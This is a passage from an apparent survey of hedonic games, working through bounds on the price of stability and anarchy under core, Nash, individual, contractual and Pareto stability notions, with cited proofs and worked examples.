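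The best local core partition can also be much worse than the optimum. In a clique of six agents with four pendants each, splitting into six stars gives each clique agent 4/5 and each pendant 1/5, for a total welfare of 9.6. But the clique agents get 5/6 each if they leave their stars and form one coalition. The 24 pendants then get nothing, and welfare drops to 5.

No other stable partition is better. Some clique member must have at least 5/6, since otherwise all six would leave together. Its own star gives it at most 4/5, so it must be in a coalition with other clique members. If that coalition also contains pendants, a short calculation shows that either nobody in it reaches 5/6 or some of the other clique members would leave, either together as a smaller clique or one of them with one of its own pendants. Without pendants, a clique member gets 5/6 only if all six are together.

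For a clique of $k+2$ agents with $k$ pendants each, the ratio is at least

$$\frac{2k(k+2)}{(k+1)^2},$$

which tends to 2. (The uniqueness proof that Carosi and colleagues give lets a clique member leave with several pendants. The local core doesn't allow this, because the pendants aren't friends with each other, but the argument above avoids that step.)

### An upper bound of 8/3

Carosi and colleagues prove the upper bound on the local core price of stability with the three-part argument from earlier, using $a=3/2$ and $b=16/9$.

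The first step is to divide each optimal coalition into single agents, pairs, triangles and paths of three agents, which reduces welfare by at most a factor of 3/2. This factor can't be smaller, because the members of a large clique each have utility of almost 1 when they are all together and 2/3 when they are split into triangles.

From there, the largest clique that would gain by leaving always leaves first. This order ensures that no agent leaves twice in a group of three or more. An agent could gain by leaving again only with a larger clique, but that clique would already have gained by leaving at the earlier step, so it would have left first. Each agent therefore keeps whatever it gets from joining such a group.

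Departures by pairs never lower total welfare. The movers must be single agents or the ends of rows of three, and a row that loses an end becomes a pair. If two row ends leave together, for example, two rows worth 8/3 become three pairs worth 3. Departures by larger groups can lower welfare, but the movers recover part of the loss:

| Agent who leaves | Welfare its old coalition loses | Least it gets in the new clique | Share recovered |
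|---|---|---|---|
| One end of a row of three | 1/3 | 2/3 | more than the loss |
| One member of a triangle | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One member of a pair | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The middle of a row of three | 4/3 | 3/4 | 9/16 |

The last case is the worst. The middle agent of a row has utility 2/3, so it leaves only for a clique of at least four, and the two agents it abandons get nothing. If several agents leave the same coalition, the share recovered is at least as high. So at least 9/16 of the starting welfare remains, and the price of stability is at most $\tfrac32\cdot\tfrac{16}9=\tfrac83$.

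The proof doesn't give a fast algorithm. No agent has utility above 2/3 at the start, so every clique of four or more would gain by leaving, and the first step requires finding the largest clique in the graph, which is NP-hard. Carosi and colleagues leave open the gap between 2 and 8/3, which is still far narrower than the gap between 2.22 and $n-1$ for Nash stability on the same graphs. The 8/3 bound doesn't apply to Nash stability, because a partition in the local core may not be Nash stable. In the example with six clique members, every pendant would gain by joining the clique.

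### Limits on size and on improvement

Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli weakened the core in two other ways in 2021. In the $q$-size core, only groups of at most $q$ agents can coordinate to leave. In the $\lambda$-improvement core, groups of any size can leave, but only if every member's utility rises by more than a factor of $\lambda$.

For fractional games, they conjectured that every partition in the $q$-size core is also in the $\lambda$-improvement core for $\lambda=q/(q-1)$, and that the $q$-size core price of anarchy is exactly $2q/(q-1)$. Demeulemeester and Peters (2024) proved both in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*. Both results allow edges to have different weights, but the weights must be symmetric.

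The case $q=2$ is short. Suppose no pair would gain by leaving, but a group of $m$ agents would. Let $i$ be the member of this group with the highest current utility $u_i$. For any other member $j$, at least one of the two wouldn't gain from a pair, so $w_{ij}/2$ is at most $u_i$ or at most $u_j$, and in both cases at most $u_i$. Agent $i$ would therefore get at most

$$\frac{(m-1)\,2u_i}{m}<2u_i$$

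in the new group. At least one member always improves by less than a factor of 2.

For larger $q$, the proof sets one agent $a$ of the group aside and divides the others into teams of $q-1$. (If they don't divide evenly, it sets several agents aside and needs one more step.) It chooses $a$ and the teams to maximize the total value of all pairs within teams minus $q$ times the sum of the team members' current utilities. Then $a$'s total value for any one team is at most $q\,u_a$.

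Suppose instead that it were higher for some team. This team and $a$ together have $q$ members, and $a$ would gain from leaving with them. Because no group of $q$ can all gain, some team member $\ell$ would not, so $\ell$'s total value for the others in this group of $q$ is at most $q\,u_\ell$. Exchanging $a$ and $\ell$ would then raise the score by

$$\bigl(a\text{'s value for the team}-q\,u_a\bigr)-\bigl(\ell\text{'s value for the others}-q\,u_\ell\bigr)>0,$$

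which is impossible because the score was already as high as it could be.

There are $(m-1)/(q-1)$ teams. Agent $a$'s utility in the whole group is therefore at most $\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{q-1}\,u_a$, which proves the first conjecture.

A larger group doesn't always offer a larger improvement. Suppose everyone has a utility of 1 and no group of up to three agents would leave. Four agents in a ring, with edges of weight 2 around the ring and weight 1 across it, would each get 5/4 by forming a coalition, but in any group of five, at least one agent improves by at most a factor of 6/5.

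### From improvement factors to welfare

To bound welfare, take an optimal coalition $D$ with $s$ members and a partition in the $\lambda$-improvement core. Some member of $D$ has a utility in $D$ of at most $\lambda$ times its current one. Remove this member and repeat the argument with those who remain, until nobody is left. Each removed agent's total value for the agents still there, divided by their number (itself included), is at most $\lambda$ times its current utility. Their number is never more than $s$, so dividing by $s$ instead can only make this smaller. The removals count every pair in $D$ exactly once, which gives

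$$\lambda\sum_{i\in D}u_i\ \ge\ \frac1s\sum_{\text{pairs in }D}w_{ij}=\frac{SW(D)}2.$$

Summing over all optimal coalitions shows that the price of anarchy is at most $2\lambda$. Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli had already proved this bound and constructed games where the price of anarchy reaches $2q/(q-1)$, so only the link between the two relaxations was missing.

The price of anarchy is thus 4 if only pairs can leave, 3 if groups of up to three can, and 2.2 if groups of up to eleven can. Most of the possible improvement comes from quite small groups. If a game has a partition that is stable against groups of every size, that partition has at least half of the optimal welfare.

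But such a partition may not exist. For pairs, one always does, and it can be found by repeatedly matching the two unmatched agents with the heaviest edge between them until no edge of positive weight is left. If two agents joined by an edge of positive weight aren't matched to each other, at least one of them has a partner it values at least as much as the other agent.

In additively separable games, stability against small groups gives a much weaker guarantee against large ones. Demeulemeester and Peters show that the improvement factor for a group of $m$ can be as high as $1+\lfloor (m-2)/(q-1)\rfloor$, which grows with $m$. Averaging prevents this in fractional games because a larger group also has a larger divisor.

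### Modified fractional games

When agents average over the other members only, group stability is easier to achieve. Monaco and colleagues determined most of the values in the following table:

| Stability notion | Edge weights | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 or 1 | 1 | at least $n/2$ for even $n$ |
| Nash | non-negative | $n-1$ | $n-1$ |
| Strong Nash | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 |
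| Core | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Core | any symmetric weights | 2 | 2 |

On unweighted graphs, the Nash stable optimum from the last section is also stable against deviations by groups of any size. As before, only leaves of stars with at least three members could gain by moving, and they aren't friends with each other. Such a leaf gains only if it joins a friend in a coalition that ends up smaller than the star it left.

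Suppose a group of leaves could all gain. Because no leaf would gain by moving alone, a coalition that one of them joins can't end up larger than it was before, so somebody must also leave it. No coalition grows, and the total number of agents is fixed, so every coalition keeps its size. Every mover therefore goes to a strictly smaller coalition, which another mover leaves for an even smaller one, and so on without end. This is impossible with finitely many coalitions. (Monaco and colleagues reach the same result by treating each star as a road that gets slower as more leaves choose it.)

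The worst strong Nash stable partition still has at least half of the optimal welfare. In each pair of the optimum, at least one agent must have a utility of 1 in the stable partition, since otherwise the two would leave together. In each triangle, at least two agents must, for the same reason. An example shows that the factor of 2 is tight. Each of the $k$ agents in a clique has its own friend outside it, and one more agent is friends with all $k$ outsiders. If the clique forms one coalition and the other $k+1$ agents form a star, nobody moves, because an outsider has a utility of $1/k$ in the star and would get at most $1/k$ by joining the clique, with or without companions. This partition has a welfare of $k+2$, while pairing each clique member with its outside friend gives $2k$.

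### The core with weights

In weighted modified fractional games, a strong Nash stable partition may not exist, for the same reason as in the fractional star. But the core is never empty, even if some weights are negative. Matching the agents by heaviest edge, as before, gives a partition that no pair would gain by leaving. No larger group would gain by leaving such a partition either, because the member with the highest current utility values each of the others at no more than that utility, and an average of such values can't exceed it.

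Monaco and colleagues proved that this matching has at least half of the optimal welfare, so the core price of stability is at most 2. They also showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4. In any core stable partition, at least one agent from each matched pair does at least as well as in the matching, so the partition has at least half of the matching's welfare. Demeulemeester and Peters later lowered the bound of 4 to 2 by comparing the partition directly with the optimum. The argument that removes agents one at a time also works with the modified divisor, with $\lambda=1$ for a partition in the core.

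Four agents on a path show that both values of 2 are tight. Let the two outer edges have weight 1 and the middle edge weight $1+\varepsilon$, with $0\le\varepsilon<1$.

| Agent | Outer pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} | Middle pair {2, 3}, others alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | $1+\varepsilon$ |
| 3 | 1 | $1+\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Social welfare | 4 | $2+2\varepsilon$ |

If $\varepsilon=0$, both partitions are core stable, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. If $\varepsilon>0$, agents 2 and 3 leave their partners for each other. No other coalition gives either of them as much, so the second partition is the only one in the core, and the price of stability is $2/(1+\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, agents 2 and 3 gain almost nothing from this deviation, but it reduces welfare by almost half.

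The optimum of this game is Nash stable, because agent 2 would get only $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ by joining agents 3 and 4. In the star with one heavy edge, the optimum is instead core stable but not Nash stable, because the light agents can join the heavy pair uninvited under Nash stability but not under the core. Whether group stability reduces welfare more or less than Nash stability therefore depends on whether the loss comes from agents leaving their partners or from agents joining uninvited.

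### Values that belong to larger groups

Sometimes a group creates value only once it is large enough, as when a task needs several workers with different skills. *The Impact of Selfishness in Hypergraph Hedonic Games* (Aloisio, Flammini and Vinci, 2020) studies games in which any set of up to $r$ agents can have a value. As in Suksompong's model of police teams, an agent's utility is the total value of all sets within its coalition that include that agent. With $r=2$, these are the symmetric additively separable games.

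Aloisio and colleagues limit deviating groups to $k$ agents. Their $k$-core is the size-limited core from above, and their $k$-Nash stability is the same as $k$-strong Nash stability. For $k\ge r$ and values that are at least 0, the price of anarchy under both notions is at most

$$r\cdot\frac{(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-r+1)}{(k-1)(k-2)\cdots(k-r+1)}.$$

For constant $r$, this grows like $(n/k)^{r-1}$, and examples show that the order of growth is right.

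The proof again removes agents one at a time, but it starts from every possible set of $k$ agents instead of from an optimal coalition. With $r=2$, take such a set and find a member who wouldn't gain by leaving with those in the set who share its optimal coalition. Remove this member and repeat. The utilities of the $k$ agents then add up to at least the total value of the pairs in the set that are together in the optimum. Summed over all sets, each agent appears $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ times and each pair $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$ times. Welfare counts each pair twice, so the ratio is at most

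$$2\,\binom{n-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-2}{k-2}=\frac{2(n-1)}{k-1}.$$

This bound also holds with negative values when $r=2$. In symmetric additively separable games, the Nash price of anarchy is unbounded even with four agents, but if two agents can leave together, the ratio is at most 6. For 100 agents, it is at most 198 if only pairs can leave together, 22 if groups of ten can, and 2 if all agents can coordinate.

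Coordination matters more when value comes from larger teams. Suppose 100 agents form ten groups of ten, and every trio inside a coalition gives each of its three members a value of 1. No set of ten or fewer agents would gain by leaving to start a new group. But each agent belongs to 36 trios in its group and would belong to 4,851 in the grand coalition, a ratio of about 135. If pairs had value instead of trios, the ratio would be 11.

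The core price of anarchy is unbounded if the deviating groups are smaller than the teams that create value. For example, if only a full team of $r$ agents has value and everyone starts alone, no smaller group can gain by forming a coalition. Under $k$-Nash stability, deviating groups of $r-1$ agents are enough if no values are negative, because they can all join the remaining agent.

Mixed signs can cause the same failure even if everyone can coordinate. For example, let agents 1 and 2 have a pair value of −2, and let the trios {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} each be worth 1. In the grand coalition, agents 3 and 4 get 1 each, but agents 1 and 2 get −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so they gain nothing by joining. It is therefore stable for everyone to stay alone, with a welfare of 0, although the grand coalition has a welfare of 2. Aloisio and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, within any set of agents,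 the total values of the pairs, of the trios and of each larger team size don't have opposite signs.

The same removal argument works for groups that share a cost. Chau, Elbassioni and Zhou (2020), in *Approximately Socially-Optimal Decentralized Coalition Formation*, study people who share things such as rides or home batteries in groups of at most $K$, where adding a member never lowers a group's cost. If members split the cost equally, a core stable partition always exists. In any such partition, some member of each optimal group pays at most an equal share of that group's cost. The same holds for the group that remains after this member is removed, and so on. The members of an optimal group of size $K$ therefore together pay at most $H(K)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$ times that group's cost, the same factor as in the network design game. They prove bounds of the same logarithmic order when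 members split the cost in proportion to what each would pay alone, or so that everyone saves the same amount.

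## Moves that need consent: individual and contractual stability

The running coach could keep Ada, Ben and Cleo in one group only because the rules let Ben and Cleo refuse to release Ada. Vetoes only remove moves, so every partition that is stable without them stays stable, but how much they help depends on who has them.

### When everyone affected must agree

Under contractual individual stability, members of both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins can veto the move, so each move helps the mover and hurts nobody. Total welfare therefore rises by at least the mover's gain in every hedonic game with numerical utilities, even when agents' likes and dislikes are not mutual. In symmetric additively separable games, any move that helps the mover raises total welfare by exactly twice the mover's gain, even without vetoes.

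Welfare is therefore a potential function, so every sequence of consented moves ends and no such move is possible from a social optimum. This makes the price of stability 1.

The optimum can still leave someone with negative utility, as it does Ada, who gets −2. As Zech and Bullinger note, this can't happen if the agents start alone, because everyone starts at 0 and can veto any loss. But when the runners start alone, the best partition they can reach has a welfare of 4 instead of 6, because Ada never lets Cleo in.

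### One veto instead of two

In the game of the seeker and the fleer, the cycle of moves ends if either the coalition being joined or the coalition being left can veto a move. If the coalition being joined can refuse, the fleer keeps the seeker out and welfare stays at 0, although the optimum is 1. If the coalition being left can refuse, the seeker stops the fleer from leaving, so the optimum is stable.

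Other asymmetric games have no stable partition under one rule or the other. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier results on additively separable games. Deciding whether an individually stable or a contractually Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete, as it is for Nash stability. Partitions of both kinds exist if the agents' values include only one nonnegative number or only one nonpositive number, for example if every friend counts 1 and every enemy −10. In games with random values, individually stable and contractually Nash stable partitions typically exist, but Nash stable partitions typically don't.

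Even where a stable partition exists, the moves may not lead to it. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) considers agents on a graph who can form only connected coalitions. If the graph has no cycle, an individually stable partition always exists, but with general preferences the moves can go on forever, even on paths and stars.

There appear to be no published bounds specifically on the price of stability under either rule. Upper bounds for Nash stability also apply to both rules wherever Nash stable partitions exist, so the price is 1 in symmetric additively separable games and in unweighted modified fractional games, and at most 1.0294 in fractional games on unweighted bipartite graphs.

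Lower bounds don't carry over, because a veto may stabilise a better partition, but some of the earlier examples still work. Ann, Bob and Carl's game shows that the price is unbounded under both rules when values are asymmetric. Bob values Ann at a large $W$ and Carl at $-2W$, but Ann prefers Carl. The optimum pairs Ann with Bob, for a welfare of $W-1$.

- Under individual stability, Ann leaves Bob for Carl, who welcomes her.
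- Under contractual Nash stability, Bob can stop Ann from leaving but can't stop Carl from joining them. Bob then has a utility of $-W$ and leaves, and the other two don't mind.

Under both rules, {Ann, Carl}, {Bob} is the only stable partition, and its welfare is 2. If Bob had both vetoes, he could block both moves, and the optimum would be stable.

*On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (2022) proves that the core price of stability is $n$ in games where all members of a coalition get the same utility, and this result indirectly covers individual stability. A greedy method repeatedly forms the coalition with the highest utility among the remaining agents. If it breaks ties in favour of larger coalitions, the result is both core stable and individually stable. Some member of each coalition in the optimal partition then does at least as well as in the optimum, so the greedy partition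 has at least $1/n$ of the optimal welfare. For the lower bound, suppose that everyone gets 1 in the grand coalition, one particular agent gets slightly more than 1 alone, and every other coalition is worth 0. That agent leaves, which needs no consent under individual stability, and everyone else gets 0. The price of stability is therefore $n$ under individual stability too.

### Fractional games with one veto

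The two rules give different results on the weighted star, in which the centre has one heavy edge and many light ones. Under individual stability, the optimum is stable because the heavy partner refuses the light agents. Under contractual Nash stability, nobody can keep the light agents out and no one they leave behind objects, so the grand coalition is again the only stable partition. The price of stability therefore still approaches $n/2$ in fractional games and $n-1$ in modified fractional games.

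In fractional games on unweighted graphs, either veto alone lowers the price of stability to at most 2. The proof compares both kinds of stable partition with a maximum matching of $\mu$ pairs.

First, the optimal welfare is at most $2\mu$, by a small change to the matching argument for triangle-free graphs. In an optimal coalition with $c$ agents and a maximum matching of $k$ pairs, the matched agents can now have up to $k(2k-1)$ friendships among themselves. Each pair has at most $c-2k$ friendships with unmatched agents, or at most 2 if there is only one such agent. Either way, the coalition has at most $kc$ friendships, so its welfare is at most $2k$.

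For individual stability, we start with the $\mu$ pairs and leave everyone else alone. A newcomer increases the divisor, so members who aren't friends with the newcomer refuse. An agent can therefore join a clique only if it is friends with every member, and all coalitions remain cliques. An agent gains by moving from a clique of $s$ agents to one of $t$ only if $t\ge s$. A clique of $t$ agents has welfare $t-1$, so the new clique gains 1 and the old one loses at most 1. Welfare therefore never falls. The sum of the squared clique sizes rises with every move, so the moves end. The final partition has welfare at least $\mu$, which is at least half of the optimum.

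For contractual Nash stability, let each unmatched agent join a pair that contains one of its friends. The coalitions are now stars and triangles, each with a welfare of at least 1. Every agent that has a friend now shares a coalition with one, and that friend vetoes its departure because they would lose by it. So no agent can move, and welfare is again at least $\mu$.

The price can exceed 1 under each rule. Suppose $x$ is friends with all members of a clique of four and with three agents who have no other friends. The optimum puts the clique in one coalition and the other four agents in another, for a welfare of 4.5. But $x$ gains by moving to the clique, whose members welcome $x$ but then refuse its three other friends. Welfare drops to 4. In every partition with higher welfare, the clique is together without $x$, so $x$ would join it. The price of stability under individual stability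 is therefore 9/8.

One example for contractual Nash stability has five agents who are all friends except for one pair, and a sixth agent whose only friend is one of the five outside that pair. The optimum leaves the sixth agent alone and has a welfare of 3.6, but it is not stable because nobody can stop this agent from joining its friend. The best stable partition pairs the sixth agent with its friend and has a welfare of 3.5, so the ratio is 36/35.

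| Price of stability in fractional games | Unweighted graphs | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.22 to $n-1$ | about $n/2$ to $n-1$ |
| Individual | 9/8 to 2 | 9/8 to $n-1$ |
| Contractual Nash | 36/35 to 2 | about $n/2$ to $n-1$ |
| Contractual individual | 1 | 1 |

### When any rearrangement would hurt somebody

Contractual individual stability concerns moves by one player at a time. A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Every Pareto optimal partition is contractually individually stable. Every social optimum is Pareto optimal and therefore also stable in this sense, so the price of stability would always be 1.

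Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016), in *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, instead divide the optimal welfare by that of the *worst* Pareto optimal partition. They interpret this ratio as the most that a society can lose by refusing any change that harms a member. Every game has a Pareto optimal partition, whereas some games have no Nash stable partition from which to compute a price of anarchy.

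In additively separable games with no negative values, the ratio is 1, because merging two coalitions never hurts anyone. With negative values, a Pareto optimal partition can have negative welfare. Suppose agent 1 values agent 2 at 1, and agent 2 values agent 1 at −2. Together they have a welfare of −1, but separating them would hurt agent 1.

Weights alone can make the ratio unbounded in fractional games. On a path of four agents whose edges have weights 1, 200 and 1, the two outer pairs have a total welfare of 2. Pairing the two middle agents would raise the total to 200, but the end agents would lose their only partners.

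On unweighted graphs, the ratio is at most $2\Delta(\Delta+1)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of friends any agent has. In a coalition of more than $\Delta(\Delta+1)$ agents, everyone's utility is less than $1/(\Delta+1)$, and dividing the coalition into stars would give everyone at least that much. Pareto optimal coalitions are therefore no larger than $\Delta(\Delta+1)$, so every agent who isn't alone has utility at least $1/(\Delta(\Delta+1))$. The agents who are alone can't be friends with each other, and Elkind and colleagues use this to show that the optimal welfare is at most twice the number of agents who aren't alone, which gives the bound.

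The bound for trees is lower, at $\Delta+2$. A path has $\Delta=2$, so a Pareto optimal partition of it has at least a quarter of the optimal welfare, however long the path is. On a path of 100 agents, the grand coalition is Nash stable but not Pareto optimal, since splitting into pairs helps everyone.

The bound for trees is nearly tight. Let a centre have ten friends, called hubs, who each have nine further friends of their own. The grand coalition of these 101 agents has a welfare of 1.98, whereas dividing them into stars around the hubs gives 18.0. But in the stars the centre is worse off. The agents around each hub have to stay with it, so a coalition of the centre and $f$ hubs gives the centre at most $f/(10f+1)$, which is highest when all ten are there. In general this example gives a ratio above $\Delta-1$. (Elkind and colleagues state $\Delta-\tfrac13$, slightly more than the example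 yields.)

In unweighted modified fractional games they proved an upper bound of 2. *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) showed that the ratio is exactly 1. The welfare of a Pareto optimal partition in these games is the number of agents that its pairs, triangles and larger cliques can cover, with a star counting as one pair. If such an arrangement doesn't cover as many agents as possible, another one covers the same agents and at least one more, so welfare can reach its maximum without anyone losing. With weights the ratio is unbounded again, but Bullinger gives an algorithm that finds a Pareto optimal partition with at least half of the optimal welfare by forming cliques from the heaviest edges first.

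In social distance games, friends of friends also count. For these games on unweighted graphs, *On Pareto Optimality in Social Distance Games*, by Balliu, Flammini and Olivetti, proves that the ratio grows in proportion to $\Delta$. In each coalition of two or more, some agent has utility at least 1/2, because otherwise dividing the coalition into stars would help everyone. An agent $t$ steps away from this one has utility at least $1/(2(t+1))$, and adding these up shows that the coalition's welfare is at least an eighth of its size. Each member has at most $\Delta-1$ friends who are alone, so the ratio is at most $8\Delta$.

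The ratio is much worse when friendships are one-sided. Suppose 100 agents form a ring and each likes only the next one. The grand coalition has a welfare of about 5.2, while 50 pairs of neighbors would have 25. The grand coalition is still Pareto optimal, because any division of the ring separates some agent from the next one and leaves it with zero utility. For a ring of $n$ agents the ratio is of order $n/\log n$, and with more complicated one-sided friendships it can be of order $n$.

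### Groups of limited size

If the number of places in each group is fixed, an agent can move only by swapping with somebody, who has to agree. Bilò, Monaco and Moscardelli, in *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions*, give the example of a conference dinner with $k$ tables and exactly one seat per guest. They study symmetric additively separable games with non-negative values and three rules for when two guests swap:

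- strict swap stability, where both must gain;
- swap stability, where one must gain and the other must not lose;
- swap stability with transferable utility, where their combined utility must rise.

As in the earlier swap games, every swap raises welfare, so the price of stability is 1 under all three rules.

The price of anarchy depends on which swaps the rule allows. Suppose three guests sit at a table for two and a table for one, and the guest sitting alone is friends with both of the others, who aren't friends with each other. Welfare is 0. Swapping with either of them would help the guest sitting alone, but the other guest would gain nothing and so wouldn't swap under the strict rule, which requires both to gain. This seating is therefore stable, and the price of anarchy is unbounded because a swap would make welfare positive.

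The price of anarchy is exactly $2k-1$, where $k$ is the number of tables, when indifferent guests agree to swap, every value is 0 or 1, and everyone has at least one friend. For the upper bound, Bilò and colleagues show that the number of friendships between two tables is at most the combined welfare of those tables. Tables with one seat need a separate argument. Each table belongs to $k-1$ pairs, and each friendship adds at most 2 to the optimal welfare, so the optimum is at most $1+2(k-1)$ times the current welfare.

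An example with three tables comes close to the bound of 5. A table for 100 seats 50 pairs of friends, and two popular guests, who are friends with everybody, sit at tables for one. Welfare is 100. Each popular guest would like to swap with somebody at the large table, but that person would lose their only friend there. Swapping both popular guests with one of the pairs would raise welfare to 492. Transferable utility hardly improves the worst case, which is then between $2k-2+\frac1{k-1}$ and $2k-1$.

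Bullinger and colleagues let group sizes vary between a minimum and a maximum, as for hiking expeditions that require groups of four to seven. Agents can then move one at a time, but a departure may leave a group that is too small. If the rules forbid such departures, the welfare arguments still apply, so a partition with the highest welfare among those whose groups all have legal sizes is contractually individually stable. In symmetric additively separable games, it is also Nash stable. The price of stability relative to this partition is therefore 1 in both cases.

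If agents can leave a group below the minimum size, there may be no stable partition even with both vetoes. Suppose groups must have two or three members, and one of four agents is friends with the other three, who aren't friends with each other. The only legal partitions consist of two pairs. Either agent in the pair without the popular agent would gain by joining the other pair, and nobody would lose. The move raises welfare, but it leaves one agent alone, so the new partition isn't legal.

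When values are one-sided, an individually stable partition may not exist, even if departures must leave a legal group. Suppose five agents form a ring, each likes only the next one, and groups must have two or three members. Someone in the group of three always likes a member of the pair and joins them, so the pair becomes the new group of three. Nobody objects to newcomers, so no partition is individually stable. Without size limits, the grand coalition would be individually stable. Bullinger and colleagues also construct games without a contractually Nash stable partition.

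If the only limit on coalition size is a maximum, a contractually individually stable partition always exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one in any additively separable game. This algorithm corrects an error in an earlier one for games without size limits.

### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

A coach who worries about runners like Ada might want to maximise something other than the sum of utilities. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, consider Nash welfare, which is the $n$-th root of the product of all $n$ agents' utilities and is unrelated to Nash stability. They apply it only to partitions in which nobody has a negative utility. If any agent has a utility of 0, the Nash welfare is 0.

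In symmetric games, every partition in which all agents have positive utility is contractually Nash stable. An agent can leave its coalition only if no other member would lose by its departure, meaning that none of them values it positively. By symmetry, it values none of them positively either, so its utility can't be positive.

If the highest possible Nash welfare is positive, any partition that achieves a positive share of it is contractually Nash stable. This doesn't hold for the sum of utilities, because a partition can reach 99% of the highest sum and still leave two friends each alone when they would rather be together.

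For exact maximisers the comparison is reversed. In symmetric games, a partition that maximises the sum of utilities is Nash stable, but one that maximises Nash welfare may not even be individually stable. Pagano and Schlenga show this failure with four agents, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are mutual friends and $d$ is friends only with $b$. Friends value each other at 1 and all others at −4.

| Partition | Utilities of $a,b,c,d$ | Sum | Nash welfare |
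|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| {a, b, c}, {d} | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first partition maximises Nash welfare, but $b$ would rather join $a$ and $c$, who would both accept the move. Only $d$ objects, so the partition is stable if members of the coalition being left can veto the move. The partition's total welfare is two thirds of the optimum.

In asymmetric games, a partition that maximises Nash welfare is still contractually individually stable if its Nash welfare is positive, since a move that helps one agent and hurts nobody would raise the product of utilities. These guarantees no longer apply if every partition leaves some agent with a utility of 0 or less. All partitions without negative utilities then have a Nash welfare of 0, so even leaving every agent alone is optimal.

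Maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard, as is maximising the sum, but approximations are enough for contractual Nash stability. For games like the one in the table, where agents value a friend at 1 and an enemy at $-n$, Pagano and Schlenga give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least $1/(n-1)$ of the highest Nash welfare. It divides the agents into pairs and triangles of mutual friends whenever such a division exists.

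## Welfare reached from an arbitrary start and in limited time

Suppose agent $a$ values $b$ at 1, $b$ values $c$ at 1, $c$ values $a$ at 1, and all other values are 0. With additive utilities, the grand coalition has welfare 3 and is the only Nash stable partition, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 1. But if $a$ and $c$ start together and $b$ starts alone, $a$ can leave to join $b$, then $b$ can leave to join $c$, and then $c$ can leave to join $a$, which restores the starting partition. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* uses this game to show that moves can cycle even when no value is negative. If the agents keep moving in this order, welfare stays at 1, a third of the optimum. If $b$ moved first instead, it would join the other two and form the grand coalition.

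The price of anarchy bounds the welfare of the final partition from any start, but only if the moves end. If they take very long to end, the welfare after a limited number of moves matters more, and if they never end, the average welfare over time matters more.

Even the final partition often has welfare far below the optimum. In symmetric additively separable games, four agents can stop at a partition with welfare 4 when the optimum is arbitrarily large. In fractional games, the optimum can exceed the welfare of the worst stable partition by a factor of order $n$.

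### Three ways to share a company's profit

The guarantees are much better in a model from Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*. Each of $n$ workers chooses one of $m$ companies, and company $k$ earns a profit of $v_k(Q)$ with a team $Q$. An extra worker never lowers the profit, and adds at least as much to a small team as to a larger team that contains it:

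$$v_k(Q\cup\{i\})-v_k(Q)\ \ge\ v_k(R\cup\{i\})-v_k(R)\qquad\text{for } Q\subset R,\ i\notin R.$$

This property is called submodularity. (Augustine and colleagues call these games convex, a word that usually means the opposite in cooperative game theory.)

They compare three payment rules:

- The Fair Value rule pays each worker the profit that the company would lose if that worker left.
- The Labor Union rule pays each worker what they add to the colleagues who joined before them.
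- The Shapley rule pays each worker the average of their Labor Union pay over all possible joining orders.

For example, suppose a company earns 1 for each skill that somebody on its team has. Dana can code and design, while Eli can only code.

| Rule | Dana's pay | Eli's pay | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Labor Union, Dana joined first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Labor Union, Eli joined first | 1 | 1 | 0 |
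| Shapley | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If all companies have the same profit function, the Fair Value and Shapley rules give hedonic games with at most $m$ coalitions. Under the Labor Union rule, pay also depends on who arrived first.

Augustine and colleagues measure total profit, which can differ greatly from total pay under the Fair Value rule. Suppose there are two companies, each with two workers, and each company earns 1 if it has any staff. Total profit is at its maximum of 2, but no worker is paid anything or would gain by switching. If three of the workers were at one company and the fourth at the other, the fourth would be paid 1. The bounds below therefore don't guarantee the workers any pay under this rule.

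### Stable teams earn at least half of the best profit

One argument covers all three rules. Let $Q_k$ be the team of company $k$ in a stable state and $Q_k^*$ its team in the optimum. Take a worker $i$ who belongs to $Q_k^*$ but now works elsewhere. By switching to company $k$, this worker would earn at least $v_k(Q_k\cup\{i\})-v_k(Q_k)$. The Fair Value and Labor Union rules pay a newcomer exactly this amount, and the Shapley rule pays at least as much because it also averages over smaller teams. Since the state is stable, $i$ already earns at least this amount. Adding up over all such workers and using submodularity, we get

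$$\sum_{i\in Q_k^*\setminus Q_k}u_i\ \ge\ v_k(Q_k\cup Q_k^*)-v_k(Q_k)\ \ge\ v_k(Q_k^*)-v_k(Q_k).$$

Summing this over all companies shows that total pay is at least the optimal profit minus the current profit. Total pay never exceeds the current profit, so the current profit is at least half the optimal profit.

The price of anarchy is therefore at most 2. An example with two workers reaches this bound under the Fair Value and Labor Union rules. Company 1 earns 1 if it employs anybody, and company 2 earns 1 only if it employs worker A. If A works at company 1 and B at company 2, total profit is 1. A would earn 1 at either company, and B adds nothing at either, so neither moves. Swapping their jobs would double the total profit. Under the Shapley rule, B would join company 1 to get half of its profit. The bound for this rule is $2-\frac1n$.

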